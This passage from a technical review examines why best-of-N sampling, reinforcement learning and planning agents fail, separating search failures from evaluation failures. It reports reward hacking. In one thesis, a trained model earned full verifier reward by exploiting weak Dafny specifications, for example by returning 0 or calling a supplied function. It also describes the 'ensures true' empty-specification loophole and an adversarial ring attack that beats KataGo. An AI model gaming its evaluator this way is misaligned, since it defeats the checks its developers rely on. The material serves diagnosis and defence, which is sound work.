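Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when such a fall begins. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w and a larger standard deviation σ_w. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

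N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, this happens at about N = 260. Raising the standard deviation of wrong answers to 1.4 lowers that to about N = 23. The formula is rough because it ignores how common correct answers are, but it shows that a small difference in spread can decide whether a given N is safe.

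Testing a reward model on pairs of answers can miss errors that appear when it chooses among many candidates. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With 1,000 candidates, accuracy depends on the highest scores, which a random pair rarely includes.

### What happens with real reward models?

Yano and colleagues tested six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark. They used an existing collection of answers to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination can make quality rise and then fall as N grows. With larger N, best-of-N often fell further behind a perfect selector, and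 in some settings its accuracy decreased.

Gui and colleagues found fewer problems over a shorter range. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data from 2024 with 32 answers per prompt. In only six of the 65 combinations were the top eighth of answers by score worse than average, and all six were on the same set of Python problems. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others made results worse as soon as they had a choice:

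| Reward model | Loss in accuracy between N = 1 and N = 32 |
|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 7.6 points |

The two studies don't conflict, because many of the falls that Yano and colleagues' theory predicts would start well beyond N = 32. The 13 reward models are at least two years old, and most of the language models that generated the 10,000-answer pools are no newer. So neither study measures how today's strongest proposers and evaluators behave together.

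Reddy and Karmakar tested more recent models as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 48 programs per problem, then Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the programs without running them. Each problem's tests measured the programs' true quality. The table shows the quality of the judge's choice as a share of what a perfect selector would have achieved.

| Judge and problems | N = 2 | N = 32 |
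|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, MBPP | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Haiku 4.5, HumanEval | 88.9% | 75.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, MBPP | 85.5% | 82.1% |

The weaker judge clearly fell further behind a perfect selector as N grew, while the stronger judge's decline could be noise. The perfect selector was improving too, so a falling share doesn't mean quality fell. The results come from only 60 MBPP problems and 18 HumanEval problems.

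The correlation between these judges' scores and true quality was a poor predictor of how well they chose programs. On a subset of problems, the correlation was only about 0.12, yet the judge's choices reached 74% of the perfect selector's quality. A random choice would also have achieved part of that 74%. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that gives many programs nearly the same score can have a low correlation and still put good programs first. On the typical problem, a prediction based on ranks came within about 4 percentage points of the measured share of the perfect selector's quality.

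Their artificial tasks show how much the curve can depend on the setting. In a tiny programming language, a simple learned evaluator's choices improved until about N = 512, but by N = 2,048 their quality had fallen to 0.10, compared with 0.83 for a perfect selector. Reddy and Karmakar predicted the same collapse in a richer language with about ten billion possible programs, but quality levelled off instead. A stronger evaluator's choices kept improving up to N = 4,096, the largest N they tried.

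### Choosing when to stop

The simplest repair is to limit N. Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled problems to choose a limit and tested it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with N = 32. The quality of the top-scoring answers predicted very well whether a limit would help, and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. An engineer who has only the ranking accuracy can therefore still judge whether a limit is likely to help, but can't work out the right N from it.

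Yano and colleagues' method decides when to stop sampling, and it needs no labels. While sampling, it fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops once it has at least 32 candidates, the other curve is wider, and N has passed the point where wrong answers should start to get the top score. With a reward model that was especially prone to overoptimization, this raised accuracy on the problems where quality would otherwise have fallen, and used fewer samples. The method depends on correct answers having the higher average score, so it could go wrong on problems where the reward model scores wrong answers higher.

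### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic method that can use a large N without always choosing the highest-scoring answer. It gives less weight to high scores on answers the proposer rarely produces. A setting, β, controls how pessimistic it is.

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(score − λ, 0) over the candidates equals β.
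3. Give each candidate the weight max(score − λ, 0)/β, so that anything below the threshold gets zero.
4. Go through the candidates in random order and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.
5. If the method accepts none, return one more random draw. (In the experiments, Huang and colleagues returned the best-of-N choice instead.)

Suppose five candidates score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows the share of choices that the weights give to each.

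| Score | β = 0.04 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 70% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.55, because two of the five candidates score above it, by 0.35 and 0.15, and that excess averages 0.1 over all five. A small β gives the same choice as best-of-N, and a larger one spreads the choice over more candidates.

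Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as the proposer does. The pessimistic method limits this factor to roughly 1/β, however large N becomes, so the harm from the reward model's errors stops growing. With the ideal β = √(ε²/C), its loss is on the order of √(C·ε²), and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N can't always match this loss, even with the ideal N. When coverage is good, its loss on the hardest problems is on the order of ε^(2/3), or about 0.05 for ε = 0.01, compared with 0.01 for the pessimistic method. But the ideal β depends on C and ε, which engineers rarely know.

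Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using four reward models and up to 8,192 candidates. The table shows the relative change in Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems, compared with a single answer.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

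Caution helped most with the weakest reward model and reduced accuracy with the best one. On one example problem, ArmoRM scored a correct answer above every wrong one, so caution wasn't needed. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best β but gave best-of-N a fixed N. They found that the two methods perform similarly when N is well chosen. They had a theoretical reason to expect this on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, because best-of-N is already close to optimal on those tasks.

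Other researchers are working on simpler kinds of caution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, draws on research into curiosity-driven exploration and needs only one reward model and no retraining.

### Is best-of-N really a poor method?

Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the case against best-of-N depends on measuring success by average reward. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, people usually pick the better of two answers, so a more natural measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system's answers win. Reward models also learn mostly from such comparisons. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a reward model's error by how often it misorders two of the proposer's answers.

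Under these measures, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It did badly before on problems where rare answers have very high rewards. Missing an answer with a reward of 100 when others have a reward of 1 greatly lowers the average reward, but in a comparison it counts as one loss at most.

The result doesn't make a large N safe, because Sriraman and Block's upper bound on the loss still contains a term that grows with N, now in proportion to N times the misordering rate. To fix this, they propose drawing N candidates, keeping the top 1/M by score, and returning one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, the system picks at random from the top 20. With 10,000 candidates, it would still pick from the top 2%, so the extra candidates wouldn't push the choice toward more extreme scores. In the example with six candidates, best-of-6 is always wrong, while a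 random pick from the top three is right two times out of three.

This method uses only the order of the scores, while Huang and colleagues' method also uses their size. Sriraman and Block prove that Huang and colleagues' method can do far worse on win rate for some problems, even with the best β. They report no experiments, and an engineer would still have to choose M. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual method where people can choose N well.

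## Reinforcement learning: never tried or wrongly rewarded

Unlike best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning changes the policy that proposes solutions. The policy samples some attempts, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. This training can make both search failures and evaluation failures permanent. If the policy never samples a good solution, the update can't reinforce one. If the reward function scores a bad solution above a good one, the update makes the bad one more common, and the good one may stop appearing at all.

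### When every attempt fails

Suppose a language model solves a problem with probability 0.001 per attempt, and training samples a group of 16 attempts. The chance that the group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The group would need 693 attempts for an even chance of containing one. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* that a solution with probability p takes 1/p attempts to appear on average.

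The other 98.4% of groups teach the model nothing under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same problem and computes its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the success has an advantage of 3.9 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. A group of K attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

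| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 that teach something |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 14.9% |

The model learns most from problems it sometimes solves. Practice on those may also improve its chances on harder ones, so a problem it has never solved can become trainable later.

Sampling more attempts per problem helps only up to a point. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, its average accuracy was 45.4% with 8 attempts per problem, 48.7% with 32, and only 45.1% with 64. With 8 attempts, adding a short hint such as "Pythagorean theorem" to some of the prompts raised accuracy to 48.9%. A small model wrote the hints without having to solve the problems. Hints picked at random worked better than the top-ranked ones, which suggests the benefit came from more varied attempts.

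If good attempts are already common, a policy may not need a special exploration method. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, prove a similar result for a much simpler problem, choosing repeatedly among many slot machines. When many machines are close to the best, a rule that simply favours those with the best results so far does nearly as well as possible, because even when it picks the wrong machine, that machine is usually good too. With only a few machines, the same kind of rule can settle on a bad one. Overman and Bayati present the link to language models only as an analogy.

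### Making the reward easier to earn

When nearly all attempts fail, an engineer can give partial credit for promising ones. A model learning to write emails might get a small reward for a grammatical sentence. This is called reward shaping, and it makes the search easier by giving the policy something to learn from before its first success. But the shaped reward is a different evaluator, and it may rank some attempts wrongly.

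*SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. The specification "ensures true" holds for every program, so it passes verification but places no requirement on the program. Under partial credit, it can score higher than a meaningful specification that fails verification. *SpecRL* therefore gives empty specifications a reward of zero.

Keeping the partial credit small doesn't necessarily make it safe. If one attempt in a group of eight earns 0.1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage under GRPO is 2.6, the same as if it had earned 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks along with the reward. Until full successes appear, the update pushes the policy towards partial credit as hard as it would towards a real solution. If another attempt in the group earns 1, the advantage of the 0.1 attempt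 drops to about −0.1.

A safer approach is to treat partial credit as a temporary hint and gradually shift the weight to the real reward. But if the shift comes too late, every attempt may collect partial credit without solving the task. The real reward is then zero for the whole group, so GRPO can't correct the habit of collecting partial credit, and an evaluation error has caused a search failure.

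Engineers may also be tempted to simplify the reward when the goal is complex. For example, a reward for good advice would have to reflect consequences that appear only years later, so an engineer may instead reward something simple, such as whether the user clicked "helpful". One alternative is to keep slow, careful judgements as the objective, apply them to a sample of attempts, and use the simple measure only to help the policy learn. This works only if the sample is enough to show where the two measures disagree.

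Rewarding novelty also changes the objective. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found that adding a novelty bonus to the reward made a model worse at things it could already do. Most new strategies fail, so a policy that explores them fails often. The paper proposes using two copies of the model, one that explores and one that never receives the novelty bonus. With the same amount of computation, this did better than standard training on both pass@1 and pass@64.

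### Both failures in one training run

For his MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The model made eight attempts at each of 618 tasks. A program that passed verification earned 1, one that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. Programs that altered the specification or switched off verification also earned 0.

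Before training, the average reward on 265 separate validation tasks was 0.022. This could mean that 2.2% of programs passed verification, in which case at most about 16% of groups of eight would contain a success. It could also mean that 22% of programs compiled and none passed. Up to 86% of groups would then contain different rewards, but the model would learn only how to write code that compiles. Logging the pass and compile rates separately would distinguish these cases.

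Whatever the reason, good programs were rare at first. The validation reward rose to 0.581 by step 430, then fell to 0.539 at step 500. The training reward reached 0.752.

Tan read the model's answers to five validation tasks where it seemed to have found the missing solutions. Some of the answers earned full reward without solving the intended problem. The specification for a task about packing cowbells into boxes required only a non-negative answer, and the model's program returned 0. The specification for a task about the area of a farm included a function that computed the answer, and the program just called it.

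In both cases the specification, which is part of the evaluator, was at fault. The verifier worked correctly. Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that change the specification or use forbidden commands. Neither program did this, so neither counts as a hack. To catch them, someone has to read the programs or test them against the original task description. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from such answers.

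Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 score a larger collection of tasks for difficulty, for how well each specification matched its description, and for whether it gave away the answer. He kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks and trained again. The validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting to the training tasks doesn't explain the decline.

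The filtering made the reward more trustworthy but successes much rarer. The average reward at the start was 0.003, so at most about 2.4% of groups of eight would contain a verified program. The second run also used harder tasks and a different answer format, so the drop from 0.581 to 0.247 doesn't measure how much the first model had exploited weak specifications.

In a third run, Tan let the model see the verifier's error messages and try up to four times. The share of validation tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. He had also switched to a larger model with 30 billion parameters, so the error messages may not have caused the improvement. In 87 of the 90 successful validation attempts he logged, the first program passed, and the model rarely repaired one that had failed.

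### Does training find new solutions?

Even with a perfectly reliable reward, training might only make a model better at producing solutions it could already find. Researchers have debated this mostly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a math problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They measured coverage with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version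 by about 9 points at k = 128. On the AIME 2024 competition, a base model could also solve almost all the problems that its trained version solved.

To check whether the base models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that RLVR concentrates a model on solutions it could already sample. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise coverage above the base model's.

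### Token limits and crossings

A crossing is the point where the base model overtakes the trained one. *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) shows that a crossing can depend on the token limit, because an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong and base models often write longer answers. The table compares DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems.

| Token limit | Base answers that hit it | Trained answers that hit it | Crossing within 64 attempts |
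|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but could be noise |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Statistically supported |

A tight token limit can also put the trained model at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, two trained models hit the limit more often than their base model and did worse than it at every number of attempts up to 64. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the trained models did better than the base model on a single attempt, and there was no good evidence that the base model overtook them with more attempts.

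Yang counts a crossing as supported only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one, after accounting for the fact that every point on the curve uses the same answers. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one passed, and only narrowly. It failed after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine.

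Some crossings are real, though. In a test on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model as the number of attempts grew, but two with 7 billion didn't. One of the two that fell behind was ProRL-1.5B, whose developers argue that long training expands what a model can solve. It led its base model by 11.4 points with one attempt but trailed by 2.1 points with 128.

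Other recent results are also mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training the small model OLMo-2-1B raised both pass@1, from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256, from 94.5% to 96.9%.

### What a gain at the first attempt costs

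Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as a mixture of strategies that it uses on all problems. Training changes how often the model uses each strategy. Using one more often means using another less often, which lowers success on problems that only the other can solve. Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers success on at least one problem.

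Suppose strategy A always solves 70% of problems and never the other 30%, while strategy B does the reverse. The base model uses A 60% of the time, and training raises this to 90%.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 66% |
| 2 | 78% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 89.5% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The curves cross at the second attempt, although the trained model can still use both strategies.

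The theorem requires strategies that are irreplaceable on some problems. In one of Liu's examples, each of three strategies is best on a different problem, but the third is almost as good as the best strategy on the other two problems. Switching entirely to the third strategy from a mixture of the other two raises success on two problems and leaves it unchanged on the remaining one. A loss on some problem is also not enough for a crossing. Liu proves that a crossing must occur if the base model's hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. If a more successful strategy can also solve them, there may be no crossing.

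Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the proof assumes that the model has a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed success rate on each problem, and that the base model already uses all of them. Under these assumptions, training can't discover a strategy or make the model better at carrying one out. The theorem explains how a crossing can arise, but it can't settle whether real training finds anything new.

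### What a crossing proves

A supported crossing proves that training made success less likely on some of the test problems. If the chance of success had risen or stayed the same on all of them, the trained model could not have fallen behind at any k.

If a trained model scores below its base model when both get many attempts per problem (large k), that doesn't prove that training found nothing new, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. In Yang's example from AIME 2024, the base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the models Yang studied, training helped with hard problems on average, and the losses at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems where the trained model had settled on a single wrong answer.

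If the curves don't cross, that doesn't prove that training discovered anything either. A base model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a solution on each attempt has only a 2.5% chance of producing it in 256 attempts, so a trained model that finds it regularly will seem to have invented it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so "new" can only mean out of reach within a realistic number of attempts.

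Pass@k also can't show why coverage fell. The policy may by chance have stopped sampling good solutions, or a faulty checker may have rejected them during training. An engineer has to examine the reward to find out.

### Three checks, in order

The engineer should first measure the success rate on the training problems, using a grader they trust, such as thorough hidden tests or an expert who reads the answers. They should do this before training starts and again as the reward changes. Even if 256 attempts at a problem all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

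| Reward during training | Success under the trusted grader | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | Good attempts are missing or very rare |
| Near zero | Clearly above zero | The reward function rejects good attempts |
| Rises | Flat or falling | The reward function accepts bad attempts |
| Rises | Rises | None yet, though some problems may be getting worse |

Next, the engineer can run the reward function on attempts known to be good or bad. This is Ng's score comparison with the reward function as the evaluator. The bad attempts should include the laziest ones, such as an empty answer, a constant, or a call to a function that the task supplies. Testing each of Tan's tasks with a program that returns 0 would have exposed the cowbell specification before training began. A tie between a lazy answer and a real solution is also a warning. If both earn 1, the policy will probably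 produce the lazy one more often at first, so the update will reinforce it more often.

The last step is to seed the training with demonstrations, which tests whether missing attempts were the problem. If the success rate rises and stays up after the demonstrations stop, missing attempts were probably the cause. If the policy learns the demonstrated behaviour and then abandons it while the reward keeps rising, the reward function probably gives a higher reward to some other behaviour. Seeding comes last because, if the reward is faulty, a better search may only find ways to exploit it sooner, which is a form of overoptimization.

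In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten that it had failed 256 times. They briefly trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then continued with GRPO. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The result suggests that a lack of good attempts had held ordinary training back. However, the researchers also selected the GRPO problems by difficulty, which may account for part of the gain.

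The demonstration can be a partial solution. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has the model finish solutions that another model began. Partial solutions can also help show whether a model fails to start on a valid path or fails to carry it through, a distinction that *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) draws. On problems where training had fixed a model on a wrong answer, Yang gave the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning. The trained model still failed on most of these problems, so a better start alone would not have repaired those failures.

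## Planning agents and the boundary between prediction and search

A planning agent tries out its options in a world model before acting, whereas a trained policy can output an action without comparing it with any other. The planning agent proposes some actions, predicts the state each one leads to, assigns each state a value, and takes the action whose predicted state has the highest value. Then it observes the result and plans again.

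A planner searches when it proposes actions, and evaluates when it predicts and values their outcomes. Its faults can be hard to classify because evaluation can include a search of its own. To predict where a chess move leads, for example, a program has to work out how the opponent will reply, which it does by searching through the possible replies. A fault in this inner search can count as a search failure or an evaluation failure, depending on which decision the engineer is diagnosing.

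### A search inside an evaluation

Suppose a program can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent has three replies, which lead to positions worth 8, 6 and −5 to the program. After B, the opponent has two replies, worth 4 and 3. The opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 3.

The general rule is called minimax. Let h(s) be the program's direct estimate of a position s, and let s′ stand for the positions one move later. The value of s is then

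- h(s), if the lookahead stops at s
- the highest V(s′), if it is the program's turn
- the lowest V(s′), if it is the opponent's turn.

The table shows two ways in which the program could go wrong about A. It values B correctly at 3 in every row.

| Lookahead after A | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Estimate of A | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 6 | −5 | −5 | B |
| Misses reply 3 | 8 | 6 | Not considered | 6 | A |
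| Misjudges reply 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | A |

In both faulty rows, the program considers A and B, overrates A, and loses 8 points by playing it. Both are evaluation failures in the choice between A and B, and Ng's score comparison classifies them that way. The faults differ in how the program handles reply 3, the opponent's best reply to A. In the second row it never considers the reply, which is a search failure, while in the third it considers the reply but scores it wrongly. The engineer can tell which happened by making the program examine reply 3. If the estimate of A drops to −5, the program had missed the reply, and a wider lookahead would help. If the estimate stays at 6, the program needs a better h.

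When h is accurate, the direction of the error also helps show which kind of move the search left out. Leaving out one of the opponent's replies can only make a move look better than it is, because the search uses the lowest value among the replies, while leaving out one of the program's own later moves can only make it look worse.

### Lookahead that a language model writes down

A language model's written reasoning can include lookahead that has little effect on its choice. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 pieces of reasoning into trees of the moves considered. The deepest line in a tree was 1.8 moves long on average, counting both players' moves. Earlier research on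 the same game estimated that people look between 4 and 6 moves ahead.

They then tried to predict the models' moves from these trees. One method scored the final positions by simple patterns, such as three in a row, and applied minimax to the whole tree. The other scored only the position right after each candidate move and ignored everything deeper. The second method predicted the moves better for every language model. On turns where the methods disagreed and one of them was right, the second method was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. Results from deleting paragraphs of the reasoning also suggested that the choice depends mostly on the shallow part.

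Language models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers took that into account, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

A model's reasoning trace can include the opponent's winning reply even when the model's estimate of its own move doesn't account for that reply. The model will then play as if it had never found the reply, and an engineer who sees it in the trace might wrongly rule out a search failure one move down.

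This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the pattern scores came from the researchers, so a language model that judged deep positions differently would also fit minimax badly, although Chen and colleagues got similar results with other patterns. Second, the average tree depth was below two, so most trees had little deep lookahead to use. The tree analysis left out GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were in the tournament, because their developers publish only summaries of the models' reasoning.

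### A misjudged position in Go

The Go program KataGo searches far more deeply, but its lookahead can still be badly wrong. Its neural network gives each possible next move a probability and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Monte Carlo tree search then grows a tree of future positions, mostly following moves that have a high probability or have done well so far in the search. Each addition to the tree is called a visit.

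In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
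|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players in normal games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so their true rates could be from about 69% to 91% and from about 58% to 84%. The drop between those two rows could therefore be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is real.

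For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. It then suddenly switches to predicting a loss, often just one move before the attacker captures the ring.

A Go board has only 361 points, so a program making ten million visits probably misjudged its moves rather than overlooking a good one entirely. A search failure probably also contributes deeper in the tree, because the network guides the search. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search will make few visits to the moves that capture it.

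More search helped KataGo, but it can make best-of-N results worse. A search that looks further ahead in Go gets closer to the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner and the network's estimate is no longer needed. In principle, enough lookahead would correct any error in KataGo's network, but it would take too much computation to be practical. In best-of-N, scoring 1,000 answers instead of ten doesn't make the reward model's score for any of them more accurate.

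### Later defences

An earlier attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon, and a simple rule about when it may pass stopped that attack in all 1,000 test games. Nobody has found such a rule for the ring attack. From December 2022, KataGo's developers instead started 0.08% of its training games from positions that occur during the ring attack. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games when that network used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

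Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences, training new attackers against each one.

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More training on attack positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

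The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's computation. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and this version lost to ring attacks too, so the convolutional network isn't the cause.

The attackers in the table all used new versions of the ring, with differences that human players find unimportant. The defended networks seem to have learned about particular rings but not how to judge rings in general.

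Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. KataGo learns by playing against itself, which may give it little incentive to explore strategies like this one. If they are right, a search failure during training led to an evaluation failure during play.

### Giving a robot planner perfect predictions

In a simulated world, an engineer can eliminate prediction errors by using the simulator as the world model. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this for a planner that receives pictures of the current scene and the goal. An encoder network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the list that would result from a sequence of actions. The planner scores the sequence by the mean squared difference between the predicted list and the goal's list, where lower is better.

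The planner uses the cross-entropy method with 30 rounds of 300 action sequences, as in Jia and colleagues' study, but keeps the best 30 of each round instead of the best ten. It scores 9,000 sequences each time it plans, and draws the first round from a bell curve centred on zero. Replacing the second network with the simulator leaves the encoder, the cost formula and the number of sequences unchanged. Gao and colleagues ran 600 episodes of each of two tasks. In OGBench-Cube a robot pushes a block to a target, and in Two-Room an agent must go through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room.

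| Task | Learned predictions | Perfect predictions | Failures with perfect predictions | Failures with no goal-reaching candidate in either logged plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 139 | 127 |
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 87 | 86 |

Perfect predictions fixed about a third of the failures on OGBench-Cube but gave no net improvement on Two-Room. In nearly all the remaining failures, no candidate in either of the episode's two logged plans would have reached the goal. Gao and colleagues conclude that search is the bottleneck on these tasks, with this cost function and number of candidates.

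The next experiment improved the proposals. The planner searches 3,000 demonstrations for the one whose start and goal are most similar to the current ones, and centres the first round of proposals on its actions. With the learned predictions and the original cost, this raised success from 66.2% to 88.3% on OGBench-Cube and from 87.7% to 98.2% on Two-Room.

On Reacher, where the planner moves a jointed arm to a target, the same change lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8%. The full IMWM system therefore checks whether the retrieved actions look clearly better than random ones and, if they don't, starts from zero as before.

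### Was it really the search?

The missing candidates are weaker evidence of a search failure than they seem, because the cost determines which sequences survive each round. A good sequence could appear in the first round, be assigned a high cost, and be dropped before the second. Its absence from later candidates would then be due to an evaluation failure.

The logs probably come from a late round. When a set contained any goal-reaching candidates, they made up about 93% to 95% of it on average. Random first-round draws would hardly ever produce such a set, but a search that had already settled on a good region would. A set with no goal-reaching candidates may therefore mean that the search settled on a bad region, but it doesn't show whether the search ever drew a good sequence.

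Gao and colleagues defend the cost function by pointing out that, when a set contains a goal-reaching candidate, it ranks one first in 95.6% of cases on OGBench-Cube and 99.6% on Two-Room. But if about 94% of the candidates in these sets reach the goal, a random pick would also reach it about 94% of the time. The test also excludes every set from which the cost function had already removed the goal-reaching candidates.

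Another of their experiments keeps the original starting point but adds a score to the cost function. The score comes from an "intuition model", which they trained on demonstrations to recognise actions that suit a given start and goal. All the results in this table use learned predictions.

| Start of the search | Cost | OGBench-Cube | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Original | 66.2% | 87.7% |
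| Zero | With intuition score | 76.8% | 98.8% |
| Retrieved demonstration | Original | 88.3% | 98.2% |
| Retrieved demonstration | With intuition score | 94.7% | 99.2% |

On Two-Room, a better cost function gains 11.1 points and better proposals gain 10.5, but making both changes gains little more than making one. Search alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. The original cost function may favour getting close to the goal on the wrong side of the wall, which would also explain why perfect predictions didn't help. On OGBench-Cube, there is stronger evidence that search causes the failures, because better proposals gain 22.1 points and the better cost function only 10.6.

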